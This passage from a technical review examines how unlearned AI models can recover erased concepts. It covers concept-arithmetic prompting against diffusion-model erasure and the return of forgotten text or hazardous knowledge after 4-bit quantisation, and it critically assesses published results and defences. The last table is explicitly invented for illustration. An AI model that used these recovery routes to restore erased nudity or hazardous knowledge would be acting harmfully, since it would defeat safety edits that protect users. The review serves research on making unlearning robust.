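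These measurements come from plain prompts and do not show which methods resist concept arithmetic, and the methods were not designed to block it. Still, the measurements suggest that a defence that changes guidance for all concepts would probably need careful limits to avoid ruining ordinary requests.

They also complicate the earlier results on resistance. To draw a zebra-shaped cake, a model must be able to combine a zebra with a cake. On GenEval's two-object prompts, the nudity edit lowered the score from 0.351 to 0.268 for UCE and to 0.240 for ESD. If erasing a zebra causes similar damage, some of the resistance that Petsiuk and Saenko found in these two methods could arise because the models are worse at combining any concepts, including a target and its detour. Attacking a concept that the edit never touched would help to distinguish this from resistance specific to the erased concept.

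Petsiuk and Saenko also recommend using a broader category that includes the target as the anchor, such as "robot" for R2-D2, because subtracting it also removes much of what makes up the target. If the guidance is (1, 0) for "robot" and (1, 0.5) for R2-D2, subtracting "robot" leaves (0, 0.5), which contains R2-D2's particular details but nothing that would make the image a robot. The cosine between this difference and the target's guidance is only 0.45, compared with 0.71 for an unrelated anchor of equal length.

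This defence works only against the attack that subtracts the anchor, and an attacker with a detour doesn't need that attack. Petsiuk and Saenko tested both broad anchors ("robot" for R2-D2, "dog" for Snoopy) and similar ones ("tennis ball" for "golf ball", "trumpet" for "French horn"), but they averaged the main results over all concepts, so the charts do not show whether the broad anchors helped. For high-risk uses, they advise keeping a separate filter on the finished images. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this and can also refuse to combine prompts.

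### Later tests

Few researchers seem to have tried concept arithmetic on newer erasure methods. The clearest case is SLUG, in which Cai, Tan and Asif compute the gradient of an erasure loss once, choose a single layer that matters for the target but little for other content, and move that layer's weights along the gradient. In Stable Diffusion, they edit the text encoder. After erasing a public figure, they added and subtracted concepts from a prompt for that person. In the example images, the original model responds to the arithmetic, but the unlearned model never draws the person.

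Cai and colleagues conclude that SLUG is robust to concept arithmetic and attribute this to the location of the edit. This makes sense in terms of P1. If the encoder produces the wrong embedding whenever the person's name appears, it will also do so in a combined prompt. The degree of modification then depends on whether the name is present and doesn't fall with distance, so $\lambda_+$ stays high and the attack is in the unfavourable case, with a cosine near zero. The harm to avocados and chairs may have the same cause.

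The test is weak evidence, though. Cai and colleagues show images but no success rates, and they did not run the same prompts on a model edited with another method, so readers cannot tell whether these combinations would have defeated ESD or AC. Their target was also a person, whereas Petsiuk and Saenko attacked objects, fictional characters and nudity. Prompts that describe the target without naming it could behave differently. Cai and colleagues write that they cannot say SLUG completely removes a concept, and they found that optimised prompts often bring it back.

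A limited search found no other test of concept arithmetic on a later method, although some may exist. Researchers know of the attack, which *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among the ways to recover a concept during generation without searching for an adversarial prompt. But robustness tests now mostly use attacks that rely on optimisation. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares nine erasure methods under five attacks, including one that optimises the initial noise, but none that adds or subtracts prompts. *BARRIER* (2026) and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) use the same three attacks, which optimise prompts or embeddings, and the latter also tests paraphrases and neighbouring concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports results for two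 of these three attacks.

CASE has been tested against adversarial prompts, learned embeddings and added noise, but not concept arithmetic, even though its global projection makes it one of the more interesting methods to try. Petsiuk and Saenko expect their concept arithmetic attack to carry over to other diffusion models because it relies on a general property of guidance, but this is untested on newer model designs. *EraseAnything++* (2026) studies erasure in rectified flow transformers, a newer type of image model, and evaluates it with adversarial prompts rather than concept arithmetic.

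## Why storing weights at low precision can undo unlearning

Quantisation can bring back an unlearned concept by accident, whereas concept arithmetic requires someone to choose prompts for that purpose. An unlearned model that passed its tests at full precision may fail them once its weights are rounded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After 4-bit quantisation, models that had apparently forgotten a set of novels could again reproduce much of the text. Their explanation concerns weights in general, so it should carry over to image models, though these need their own tests.

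### How rounding works

The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, takes a group of weights, such as one row of a matrix, and finds the largest absolute value among them. With $N$ bits per weight, this value sets the step size $\Delta$, and every weight $w$ moves to the nearest multiple of it:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

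The whole number $\mathrm{round}(w/\Delta)$ is the weight's code. The computer stores the codes and one step size per row, and multiplies each code by its row's step size when it uses the weights. Codes run from −7 to 7 at 4 bits (INT4) and from −127 to 127 at 8 bits (INT8).

Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.7. The step is then 0.7/7 = 0.1 at INT4 and 0.7/127 ≈ 0.0055 at INT8. If unlearning changes another weight in the row from 0.212 to 0.213, the result depends on the format:

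| Format | Spacing near 0.2 | 0.212 becomes | 0.213 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 0.1 | 0.2 (code 2) | 0.2 (code 2) |
| INT8 | about 0.0055 | 0.2094 (code 38) | 0.2150 (code 39) |
| bf16 | about 0.001 | 0.2119 | 0.2129 |
| fp16 | about 0.00012 | 0.2120 | 0.2130 |

The edit vanishes at INT4. At INT8 it grows from 0.001 to 0.0055, because the weight's values before and after the edit happen to lie on either side of a rounding boundary. An edit of the same original size, from 0.210 to 0.211, would have vanished at INT8 too.

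The last two formats, bf16 and fp16, are the 16-bit floating-point types developers usually keep a model in before quantisation. The gap between neighbouring values in these formats shrinks as numbers get closer to zero, so it is eight times smaller near 0.02 than near 0.2. An integer grid uses one step size for a whole row of weights, so a single large weight makes the step coarser for all the others.

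The formula above follows *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues divide by 8 and 128 instead of 7 and 127. With their divisors, 0.212 and 0.213 both get the INT8 code 39, so the example edit would be lost at 8 bits as well. More elaborate 4-bit schemes include NF4, GPTQ and AWQ. NF4 uses 16 unevenly spaced values that are closer together near zero. GPTQ and AWQ first process some sample text, then adjust the rounding or scaling to keep the errors small.

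### Why a careful edit is easy to lose

Zhang and colleagues start with how developers train a model to forget. The training objective usually has one part that lowers performance on the material to be forgotten (the forget set) and another that protects performance on other material (the retain set). Developers also use small learning rates, which keep each update to the weights small. The MUSE benchmark for unlearning in language models uses a peak rate of 0.00001, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B at a peak rate of 0.0003, thirty times as high.

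So the unlearned weights stay close to the original ones, and rounding to a coarse grid will give most of them the same codes as the originals. The quantised unlearned model is then nearly the same as the quantised original. Since 4-bit quantisation preserves much of what an ordinary model has learned, the forgotten material should come back. By the same reasoning, an edit designed to better preserve other abilities should be easier to undo, and 8-bit quantisation, with steps about 18 times finer, should do much less harm.

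Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE's two collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the forget set less and less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes it less likely, but eases off once the text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. They ran each method alone and with either of two constraints, further training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on it. To measure verbatim recall, they gave the model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real text. They also asked questions about the forget set and the retain set. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct text. These are the results for the novels:

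| Model | Verbatim recall | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels, full precision | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the novels, 4-bit | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty, full precision | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
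| The same, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| The same, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone, at all three precisions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 4 bits, the model with the prediction penalty behaves much like the quantised original on all three measures. Unlearning had halved its score on the retain set, and rounding brought that score back to the quantised original's level. This suggests that rounding reversed the edit, including its side effects, rather than merely damaging the unlearned model. Rounding to 8 bits changes little. GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as round-to-nearest on the news articles, so using sample text did not help.

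Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with a constraint, models retained an average of 21% of the forget-set knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The two percentages seem to have different baselines. For the model in the table, they give 13% and 89%, and the 89% is its score of 75.6 divided by the quantised original's score of 85.3. Relative to the full-precision original, it would be 76%. With that baseline for all four constrained methods and both collections, and with recall and questions weighted equally, the published scores average about 23% before quantisation and 62% after it. That is still a large recovery, but the reported 83% is relative to an original that has itself lost some knowledge.

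The retrained model, which never saw the novels during this training, provides a second baseline. It still scores 24.1 on the forget-set questions at 4 bits, so the unlearned model's 34.6 is about ten points too high. The gap on verbatim recall is 62 points, which is much stronger evidence of recovery.

Plain gradient ascent scores zero on the forget set at every precision, but it also scores zero on the retain set. Training without a constraint has left the model unable to answer anything, so its zero on the forget set doesn't show that unlearning survives quantisation. NPO without a constraint also scored zero on both sets at full precision, but on the news articles 4-bit quantisation partly restored the model's performance, raising its score to 25.4 on the forget set and 27.9 on the retain set.

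### What shared rounding leaves out

Zhang and colleagues incorrectly state that an edit must exceed the step size to show up in the quantised weights. An edit that large guarantees a change, but a smaller one can also cause it. On a grid with steps of 0.1, an edit from 0.249 to 0.251 moves the rounded weight from 0.2 to 0.3.

How much this matters can be worked out with a calculation, which is not an experimental result and makes some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the weights lie uniformly between the grid points, the step is 0.1, and unlearning adds 0.001 to every weight. Then 99 weights in 100 keep their codes, and one in 100 crosses a boundary and jumps by 0.1. The average change is

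$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

exactly the size of the original edit. Rounding has replaced many small changes with a few large ones and kept the average.

Rounding adds noise, and its effect depends on how many weights act together. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 such weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. The edit shifts the output by 10 at full precision. After rounding, about 100 weights cross a boundary, and the shift is still about 10, give or take 1. With only 100 weights, the shift should be 0.1, but there is a 37% chance that no weight crosses a boundary and the edit disappears. In general, the noise as a fraction of the shift is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of crossings. The example favours the edit's survival because all the changes push the output the same way. That is plausible to some extent for the forget set, because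 a gradient update to a matrix is proportional to the inputs that produced it. For unrelated inputs, the jumps would mostly be noise.

Two models can share 99% of their codes and still behave differently, so a count of matching codes does not prove that a concept has returned. Testing for that requires running the quantised model and checking whether the concept appears in its images.

Rounding could also undo unlearning through a mechanism unrelated to crossings. It moves each weight by up to half a step, 0.05 in the example, and by 0.025 on average, which is 25 times the size of the edit. If the model forgets only within a small region around its unlearned weights, an error of this size could carry it out of that region, even though the error has no particular direction. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation. Both mechanisms may operate at once, but they need different remedies: larger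 edits for the first and a wider region of forgetting for the second.

### What later tests found

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how much unlearning changes individual weights. They compared six existing methods on two 8-billion-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, mainly using multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest interval on the NF4 grid, which is about 0.00084 wide. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that quantisation rounds such changes away.

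Their accuracy figures don't support this. The original Llama model answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with NPO, it answered 44.3% at bf16 and 42.3% at NF4. If NF4 had erased the edit, accuracy should have returned to near the original level. They give no score for the quantised original, which will be somewhat below 76.3%, but ordinary quantisation loss is unlikely to account for a gap of 34 points. This fits the calculation above, because even if only one weight in 828 crosses a boundary, millions of values change in a model of this size. The weight changes, at roughly 0.000001 to 0.000018, are also smaller than the bf16 spacing for a weight near 0.01 (about 0.00006), yet the unlearning was plainly visible at bf16.

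Recovery did occur in some of their tests. Gradient ascent on the biology questions went from 26.0% at bf16 to 31.0% at NF4. The largest rise was on cybersecurity questions with Qwen, where a variant of NPO gained 13.3 points from a starting accuracy of 27.0%. The original model had scored 53.7%, so quantisation restored half of what unlearning had removed. Other cells in the same table show no change or a slight fall. (The text of the paper speaks of gains of 6 to 7 points for gradient-based methods, which doesn't match the table.)

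Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, come closest to repeating the original experiment. They used the same benchmark, the same two unlearning methods and the same constraints, but got a different result. When they trained all the weights, 4-bit quantisation lowered most forget-set scores, and none rose by more than 1.4 points. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, verbatim recall of the novels was 0.0 at both full precision and 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had measured 13.0 and 75.6 for a method with the same name. In the newer experiments, the quantised original model still scored 94.8 on recall, so rounding had not turned the unlearned model back into the original.

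Abitante and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as consistent with the rounding argument, but 4-bit quantisation mainly degraded knowledge that the model should have kept. There was also little to recover on the news articles, because some of the edits had barely worked. Gradient ascent with further training on the retain set, for example, only lowered verbatim recall from 56.9 to 52.2. The two groups chose their training settings separately, which is a likely reason for the disagreement. The same unlearning method can move the weights by different amounts under different settings, as ESD does on image models.

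A third test concerns adapters, small sets of additional weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained adapters to make Llama 3 8B forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors. They then simulated INT4 rounding of the adapter weights:

| Method | Forget-set accuracy, bf16 | Simulated INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 |
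| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.151 |

These are partial recoveries, and SalUn's is slight, because methods that failed to make the model forget scored about 0.6. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed. Rounding probably weakened the edit by distorting it. Shared rounding is a poor explanation because the grid takes its step size from the adapter's own weights, so the edit can't disappear between grid points as a change of 0.001 does in a row whose largest weight is 0.7.

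Khan and Sohel call INT8 harmless because forget-set accuracy in their simulation was 0.000 for every method. But that includes NPO, which had not made the model forget and scored 0.636 at bf16. The INT8 simulation must have broken either the model's answers or the measurement of them, so the INT8 results don't show whether the forgotten material comes back.

Khan and Sohel also merged the adapters into the main weights and quantised the result with standard software. This reversed the order, with real INT8 raising gradient ascent's forget-set accuracy from 0.070 to 0.110 and GradDiff's from 0.043 to 0.071, while NF4 lowered them to 0.014 and 0.003. They conclude that merged models do not recover at 4 bits. But they don't report retain-set accuracy for the merged models, so some of the drop may be general damage to the model.

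Together, these tests support a weaker claim than the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Quantisation to 4 bits can restore much of what a model has forgotten, and did so very thoroughly in their experiments, but other edits survived it with little or no loss. The evidence that 8 bits is safer is fairly good for the models Zhang and colleagues tested, although the small recoveries in merged models are a counterexample.

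### Larger edits to fewer weights

If quantisation erases edits because they are small, one remedy is to make them larger. Making larger edits to every weight would damage the model's other abilities, so most proposals also restrict the edits to the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, measures how sensitive the forget loss is to each module of the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer. It then trains only the modules above a high threshold, such as the top 5%, at learning rates 5 to 20 times the usual one. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, this lowered 4-bit recall of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the 13.6 of a model retrained without them, but the score on the retain set also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With the other constraint, SURE left almost no recall, but the model's score on a test of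 truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the training settings.

MANSU, the method of Sadhu and colleagues, sets a minimum size for each weight change. It first estimates which feed-forward layers cause the model to give the answers it should forget, then trains only about 3% of the weights. Editing fewer weights lets each one change more for the same harm to other abilities, but only by the square root of the reduction, which here is a factor of about 5.6. They estimate that the edit would have to be confined to less than 0.001% of the weights for this alone to make the changes as wide as an NF4 interval. MANSU therefore enlarges every smaller change to that width after training.

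On the biology questions, MANSU's accuracy was 43.0% at bf16 and 39.0% at NF4, and general knowledge fell by only 3 points. Sadhu and colleagues set the minimum size of a weight change to NF4's narrowest interval, so a change of that size can still stay within a wider interval and be lost. Their claim that the minimum guarantees survival by construction is therefore too strong. Even a change that survives in the weights may not change the model's behaviour, and the location of the edit seems to matter at least as much as its size. At NF4, accuracy rose by 2.8 points when they applied the minimum to the layers that mattered *least* for the answers, but fell by 0.8 points when they kept the well-chosen layers and left the minimum out.

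*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also edits only a few feed-forward layers. The method chooses them by corrupting the input and checking which layers bring back the right answer when their normal activity is restored. Training then pushes the internal representation of the forget set away from its original position, while a projection removes the parts of each update that would disturb retained knowledge. The paper reports "no evident knowledge recovery" at either 4 or 8 bits, but its main text gives no figures for this test, so it is hard to judge how much recovery would have counted as evident.

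Adapters offer another way to concentrate an edit. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, whose product is the edit:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, and $\alpha$ scales the edit. Abitante and colleagues expected this restriction to allow higher learning rates, and so larger changes, without much harm to other abilities. They merged the adapter into $W_0$ before quantisation, so the rounding applied to the combined weights, whereas Khan and Sohel's simulation rounded only the adapter.

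LoRA mostly helped the model keep the knowledge it was meant to retain. With NPO and further training on the retain set, it raised the 4-bit score on retained questions about the novels from 50.2 to 58.1. In the best case, gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the LoRA model had almost no recall of the novels and no correct answers about them at 4 bits, while its retained knowledge was close to that of the quantised original (50.3 against 51.1). But the unlearned knowledge did not return when all the weights were trained either, so these experiments can't show that LoRA prevents recovery.

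### Flatter loss regions and wider margins

The other group of remedies accepts that rounding will disturb the weights and tries to make the forgetting less sensitive to it. For a small disturbance $\delta$ of the weights $W$, the training loss changes by approximately

$$L(W + \delta) - L(W) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss at $W$ and $H$ its curvature. If both are small, the model sits in a flat region and rounding should make little difference.

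Khan and Sohel give a reason to expect that a careful edit leaves the model sensitive to small changes in its weights. If a short move through weight space, of length $\rho$, raises the loss on the forget set by a large amount $M$, the slope somewhere along the way must be at least $M/\rho$. Provided the slope doesn't change too quickly, it will still be steep at the end. They then derive a minimum amount of recovery from this, but that doesn't follow, because a steep slope means only that a change in the wrong direction can undo much of the unlearning, and rounding errors need not point in that direction.

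Wang and colleagues look for weights where the forget loss curves sharply compared with the retain loss. During training, they compute the forget loss with the rows containing these weights already rounded, so the model has to learn to forget despite the rounding. They also train only the layers that affect the forget set most relative to the retain set. The table gives their results on the news articles for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty. The figures for the standard edit are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so they are not an independent replication of the recovery.

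| Model | Verbatim recall | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Standard edit, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE, 4-bit | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With the flatter region, 4-bit | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

The method reduces the recovery but does not eliminate it when measured against the full-precision edit. The retrained model is arguably a fairer standard, and the method comes close to it on both forget-set measures but scores lower on retain-set knowledge. The method also lowered verbatim recall from about 33 to 26.0 with AWQ and 23.5 with GPTQ.

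Pushing harder for flatness can ruin the model. Khan and Sohel's DurableUn-SAF trains the model to forget both at full precision and under simulated INT4 rounding of all its linear layers. Forget-set accuracy stayed at about 0.04 in both cases, but retain-set accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.521 for gradient ascent. Khan and Sohel found no intermediate setting that combined forgetting, retained ability and resistance to rounding. Their method passes the test for much the same reason as plain gradient ascent did in the earlier experiments.

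The last idea concerns the scores that a language model gives every possible next token and then turns into probabilities. If the forgotten token scores only slightly below its rivals, small disturbances such as rounding errors can make it score highest again. A wider gap makes this less likely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) introduces MASC, a method that trains on this gap directly. MASC compares the original token's score with the combined score of its strongest rivals and stops training when, at enough positions in the text, the original token no longer dominates.

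Di Gennaro and colleagues also prove a bound on verbatim recall. If the original token has a probability of at most $\rho$ at $m$ positions in a passage, the model reproduces the whole passage exactly with a probability of at most $\rho^m$. For 18 positions and $\rho = 0.5$, that is about 4 in a million, but if rounding raised $\rho$ to 0.9, the bound would be 15%. They designed MASC to save computing time, and its stopping rule ends training as soon as the gap is acceptable, which leaves little margin for rounding. Resistance to rounding would probably require a stricter threshold, which would do some damage to the rest of the model.

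## What tests of quantised image models show

Researchers have tested quantisation on unlearned image models far less than on language models. A limited search found three relevant experiments. Mansi and colleagues ran unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion in 16-bit formats, and Cai and colleagues loaded one at 8 bits and published example images. In *RAZOR* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues went down to 4 bits, but only with CLIP, which does not generate images. The search found no INT4 or NF4 test of an unlearned version of Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL or the newer FLUX models, though one may exist.

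### Sixteen-bit formats

Mansi and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two variants of their method, TRuST. The CIP variant reduces the number of weights that strongly affect the concept, and the CSR variant weakens their effect. They ran each edited model in fp32, the 32-bit format common in training, and in the two 16-bit formats. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the I2P prompts and under UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that optimises prompts against the unlearned model.

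| Variant and test | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP, UnlearnDiffAtk | 4.9% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| CSR, UnlearnDiffAtk | 5.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CIP, I2P prompts | 0.83% | 0.84% | 0.87% |
| CSR, I2P prompts | 0.98% | 0.97% | 0.96% |

The differences between formats are small enough to be chance. All six UnlearnDiffAtk rates match a whole number of successes in 1,180 attempts. If each test did use 1,180 attempts, the attack on CIP succeeded 58 times at fp32 and 46 times at fp16. That difference of 12 has a standard error of about 10, even if every attempt was independent. Image quality also changed little. The largest shift was a fall from 0.837 at fp32 to 0.797 at bf16 in CIP's score on TIFA, which uses questions about an image to check whether it matches its prompt.

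So converting these models to 16 bits seems safe, but this is an easy test. Several of the language-model studies started from bf16 weights and then quantised them. By a rough estimate, INT4 would be much harder. Mansi and colleagues trained CIP for about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. An optimiser such as Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so if they used one, no weight moved by much more than 0.01. In the earlier example of a row whose largest weight is 0.7, that is ten times the bf16 spacing near 0.2 but only a tenth of the INT4 step. Mansi and colleagues present the precision test as a test of robustness to quantisation, but it gives no information about recovery at low bit widths.

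The absolute rates in the precision test are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against CIP 4.9% of the time at fp32 in this test, but only 1.2% of the time in the main comparison. CIP's rate on the I2P prompts is 0.83% in the precision test and 0.11% in the main comparison. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a reason. The number format can't explain the gap, because none of the three formats produces a rate near 1.2%. CIP's scores on harmless prompts also differ between the two tables, so Mansi and colleagues may have used another edited model or another set of prompts. The comparison between formats is still usable, but anyone extending it to INT4 should use 4.9% as the baseline rather than 1.2%.

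It is also unclear from the test's description whether new adversarial prompts were optimised for each format. If prompts were reused, a success rate could fall simply because the prompts no longer fitted the slightly changed weights.

### Stable Diffusion at 8 bits

Cai and colleagues come closest to testing what a host would do to save memory. They used SLUG, which edits a single layer of the text encoder, to erase a public figure from Stable Diffusion in fp16, then loaded the model's weights as 8-bit integers. The unlearned model could not draw the person at either precision, although the original model could at both. The unlearned model's images of other subjects looked much the same.

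Cai and colleagues include the original model for comparison, which helps distinguish successful erasure from general damage. But they show only example images and report no success rates. A quantised model that drew the person in 10% of its images would still have a 35% chance of never drawing them in ten independent tries. They also used 8 bits, the precision at which unlearning mostly survived in Zhang and colleagues' language models.

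Cai and colleagues don't specify which parts of the model they loaded at 8 bits. SLUG's edit is in the text encoder, so if they loaded only the noise-prediction network at 8 bits, the test left the edited weights unrounded.

### CLIP at 8 and 4 bits

Ranjan and colleagues report the only 4-bit results. Their method, RAZOR, gives a layer or attention head a higher score the more strongly it affects the forget set and the less its gradients on the forget and retain sets agree. It edits the highest-scoring parts first, then edits more until the model has forgotten enough.

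They compared RAZOR with SLUG, SalUn and two other methods, SSD and LoTUS. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, and LoTUS trains the model to make uncertain predictions about it. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Method | Accuracy on forget set: full precision → 8-bit → 4-bit | Accuracy on retain set: full precision → 8-bit → 4-bit |
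|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.0 → 60.5 → 62.5 | 25.0 → 24.8 → 24.7 |
| LoTUS | 54.0 → 62.5 → 64.5 | 35.0 → 34.7 → 34.6 |
| SalUn | 97.0 → 88.6 → 88.9 | 83.0 → 82.2 → 82.0 |
| SLUG | 67.5 → 68.1 → 68.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 → 86.4 |
| RAZOR | 52.5 → 53.0 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 88.1 → 87.9 |

Quantisation harmed SSD and LoTUS almost entirely by weakening their forgetting. Across all three datasets in the comparison, it raised their forget-set accuracy by 8 to 16 points and cut their retain-set accuracy by only about 1% of its value. SLUG and RAZOR lost little forgetting or retain-set accuracy. SalUn's results were mixed. Its forget-set accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, where it had barely forgotten anything, but rose by 11 points on images from LAION-400M, a large web collection.

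Ranjan and colleagues conclude that quantisation disproportionately harms methods that update the entire model, and that edits to a few selected layers are more robust. This would fit the idea from research on language models that larger edits to fewer weights survive rounding better. But they don't report how large the weight changes were, and the methods differ in many ways besides where they edit. SSD and LoTUS had already badly damaged the model at full precision, with retain-set accuracies of 25% and 35% on CIFAR-10. Rounding might affect such a damaged model in unusual ways.

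The size of the recovery is uncertain too. To measure forgetting, Ranjan and colleagues compare each image with one prompt for the forgotten class and one for retained content. If this is a choice between two answers, random guessing would score about 50%, and SSD's 62.5% at 4 bits is not far above that. They give no score for the original model at any precision, but a version of RAZOR trained without its forgetting term scored 96%. Relative to that score, SSD regained roughly a quarter of what it had removed.

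The results at different precisions don't fit the rounding argument either. Under that argument, recovery should be far greater at 4 bits than at 8, but most of the rise for SSD and LoTUS had already happened at 8 bits. On LAION-400M, SSD's forget-set accuracy was higher at 8 bits (58.4%) than at 4 (54.4%).

A more basic reason for caution is that in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the retain-set accuracy at 8 bits equals the full-precision figure divided by 1.01, to within 0.01. For example, 89.00 becomes 88.12 and 25.00 becomes 24.75. Rounding errors would normally affect different models and datasets by different amounts. Ranjan and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and until someone repeats the measurements, the table is weak evidence even about CLIP.

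The RAZOR paper also applies the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 but reports no quantised results for those models. Its claim that forgetting stays stable under quantisation therefore rests only on tests of CLIP. These tests have some bearing on Stable Diffusion, because RAZOR edits Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP. But matching a photograph with one of two prompts is very different from generating an image of its subject. A text encoder could appear to have forgotten a concept in the matching test and still give the noise-prediction network enough information to draw it.

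### Why image models may react differently

The rounding argument applies to any network's weights, but the way diffusion models use their weights could help or hinder recovery. There are no direct measurements at low precision, so the effects are conjecture.

A diffusion model applies the same rounded weights at each of its 50 or so steps. The same errors therefore recur and could build up, although each step also responds to the current image and may correct part of an earlier mistake. Guidance can enlarge some of these errors. Suppose rounding changes the prediction without the prompt by $e_\varnothing$ and the prediction with it by $e_c$. The sampler's combined prediction then changes by

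$$e_\varnothing + s\,(e_c - e_\varnothing).$$

If both predictions shift by 0.004, the total shift is also 0.004. If only the prediction with the prompt shifts, a guidance scale of 7.5 turns 0.004 into 0.03. Guidance would amplify a partial return of the zebra in this way, but it would also amplify unrelated prompt-dependent errors that only spoil the picture.

Two models that both count as "4-bit Stable Diffusion" could give opposite results, depending on whether the text encoder was quantised. Someone who wants to save memory might quantise only the noise-prediction network, which is by far the larger part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. That would round the weights edited by ESD or UCE but leave an edit to the text encoder, such as SLUG's, intact. If the text encoder is quantised too, its rounding errors reach every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.

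Edits confined to cross-attention might survive quantisation better than their size suggests, because they act on a specific input. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each token by 768 numbers. Suppose that for "zebra" each number is 1 or −1, and that an edit to one row of $W_v$ must raise the corresponding entry of the token's value vector by 1. The smallest such edit changes each of the row's 768 weights by 1/768, or about 0.0013, with signs that match the token's.

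With an INT4 step of 0.05, each weight has a 2.6% chance of crossing a rounding boundary. About 20 of the 768 weights should cross, each changing the output by 0.05, so the expected total is still 1, with crossing noise of about 0.22. Although about 97% of the codes stay the same, most of the edit's effect on "zebra" probably survives. This again assumes that the weights lie evenly between grid points. The calculation also covers only a single row, and later layers might magnify the remaining error.

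### How to separate recovery from poorer images

A sound test needs both the original and the unlearned model, each at full and at low precision. Abitante and colleagues explain that a quantised unlearned model can end up identical to the quantised original. This is why the low-precision original is essential. If that happened in an image model, the full-precision original would be the wrong comparison, because rounding would also have damaged the restored concept.

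The researchers should test all four models with the same prompts, seeds (which fix the initial noise), sampler and guidance scale. The prompts should include some for a control concept, such as a horse, that the edit was meant to leave unchanged. They should also state the rounding scheme and which parts of the model they quantised.

The invented results below show why the comparison needs every part. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 images that contain the requested animal, corrected for the detector's errors.

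| Invented results | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras, original, full precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Zebras, original, INT4 | 72% | 72% | 9% |
| Zebras, unlearned, full precision | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Zebras, unlearned, INT4 | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Horses, unlearned, full precision | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Horses, unlearned, INT4 | 70% | 70% | 9% |
| Share of the erased ability restored | 38% | 0% | 17% |

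In case A, quantisation lowers the original model's zebra rate from 90% to 72%, a factor of 0.8. If it did nothing to the unlearned model except degrade its images in the same way, that model's rate would fall from 6% to 4.8%. It rises to 30% instead. With $O$ for the original model's rate, $U$ for the unlearned model's, and the subscripts $f$ and $q$ for full and low precision, the restored share is

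$$R = \frac{U_q - kU_f}{O_q - kU_f}, \qquad k = \frac{O_q}{O_f}.$$

In case A this gives (30 − 4.8)/(72 − 4.8) = 37.5%. A value of 0% means the change is no more than the general loss of quality would predict, and 100% means the quantised unlearned model draws zebras as often as the quantised original.

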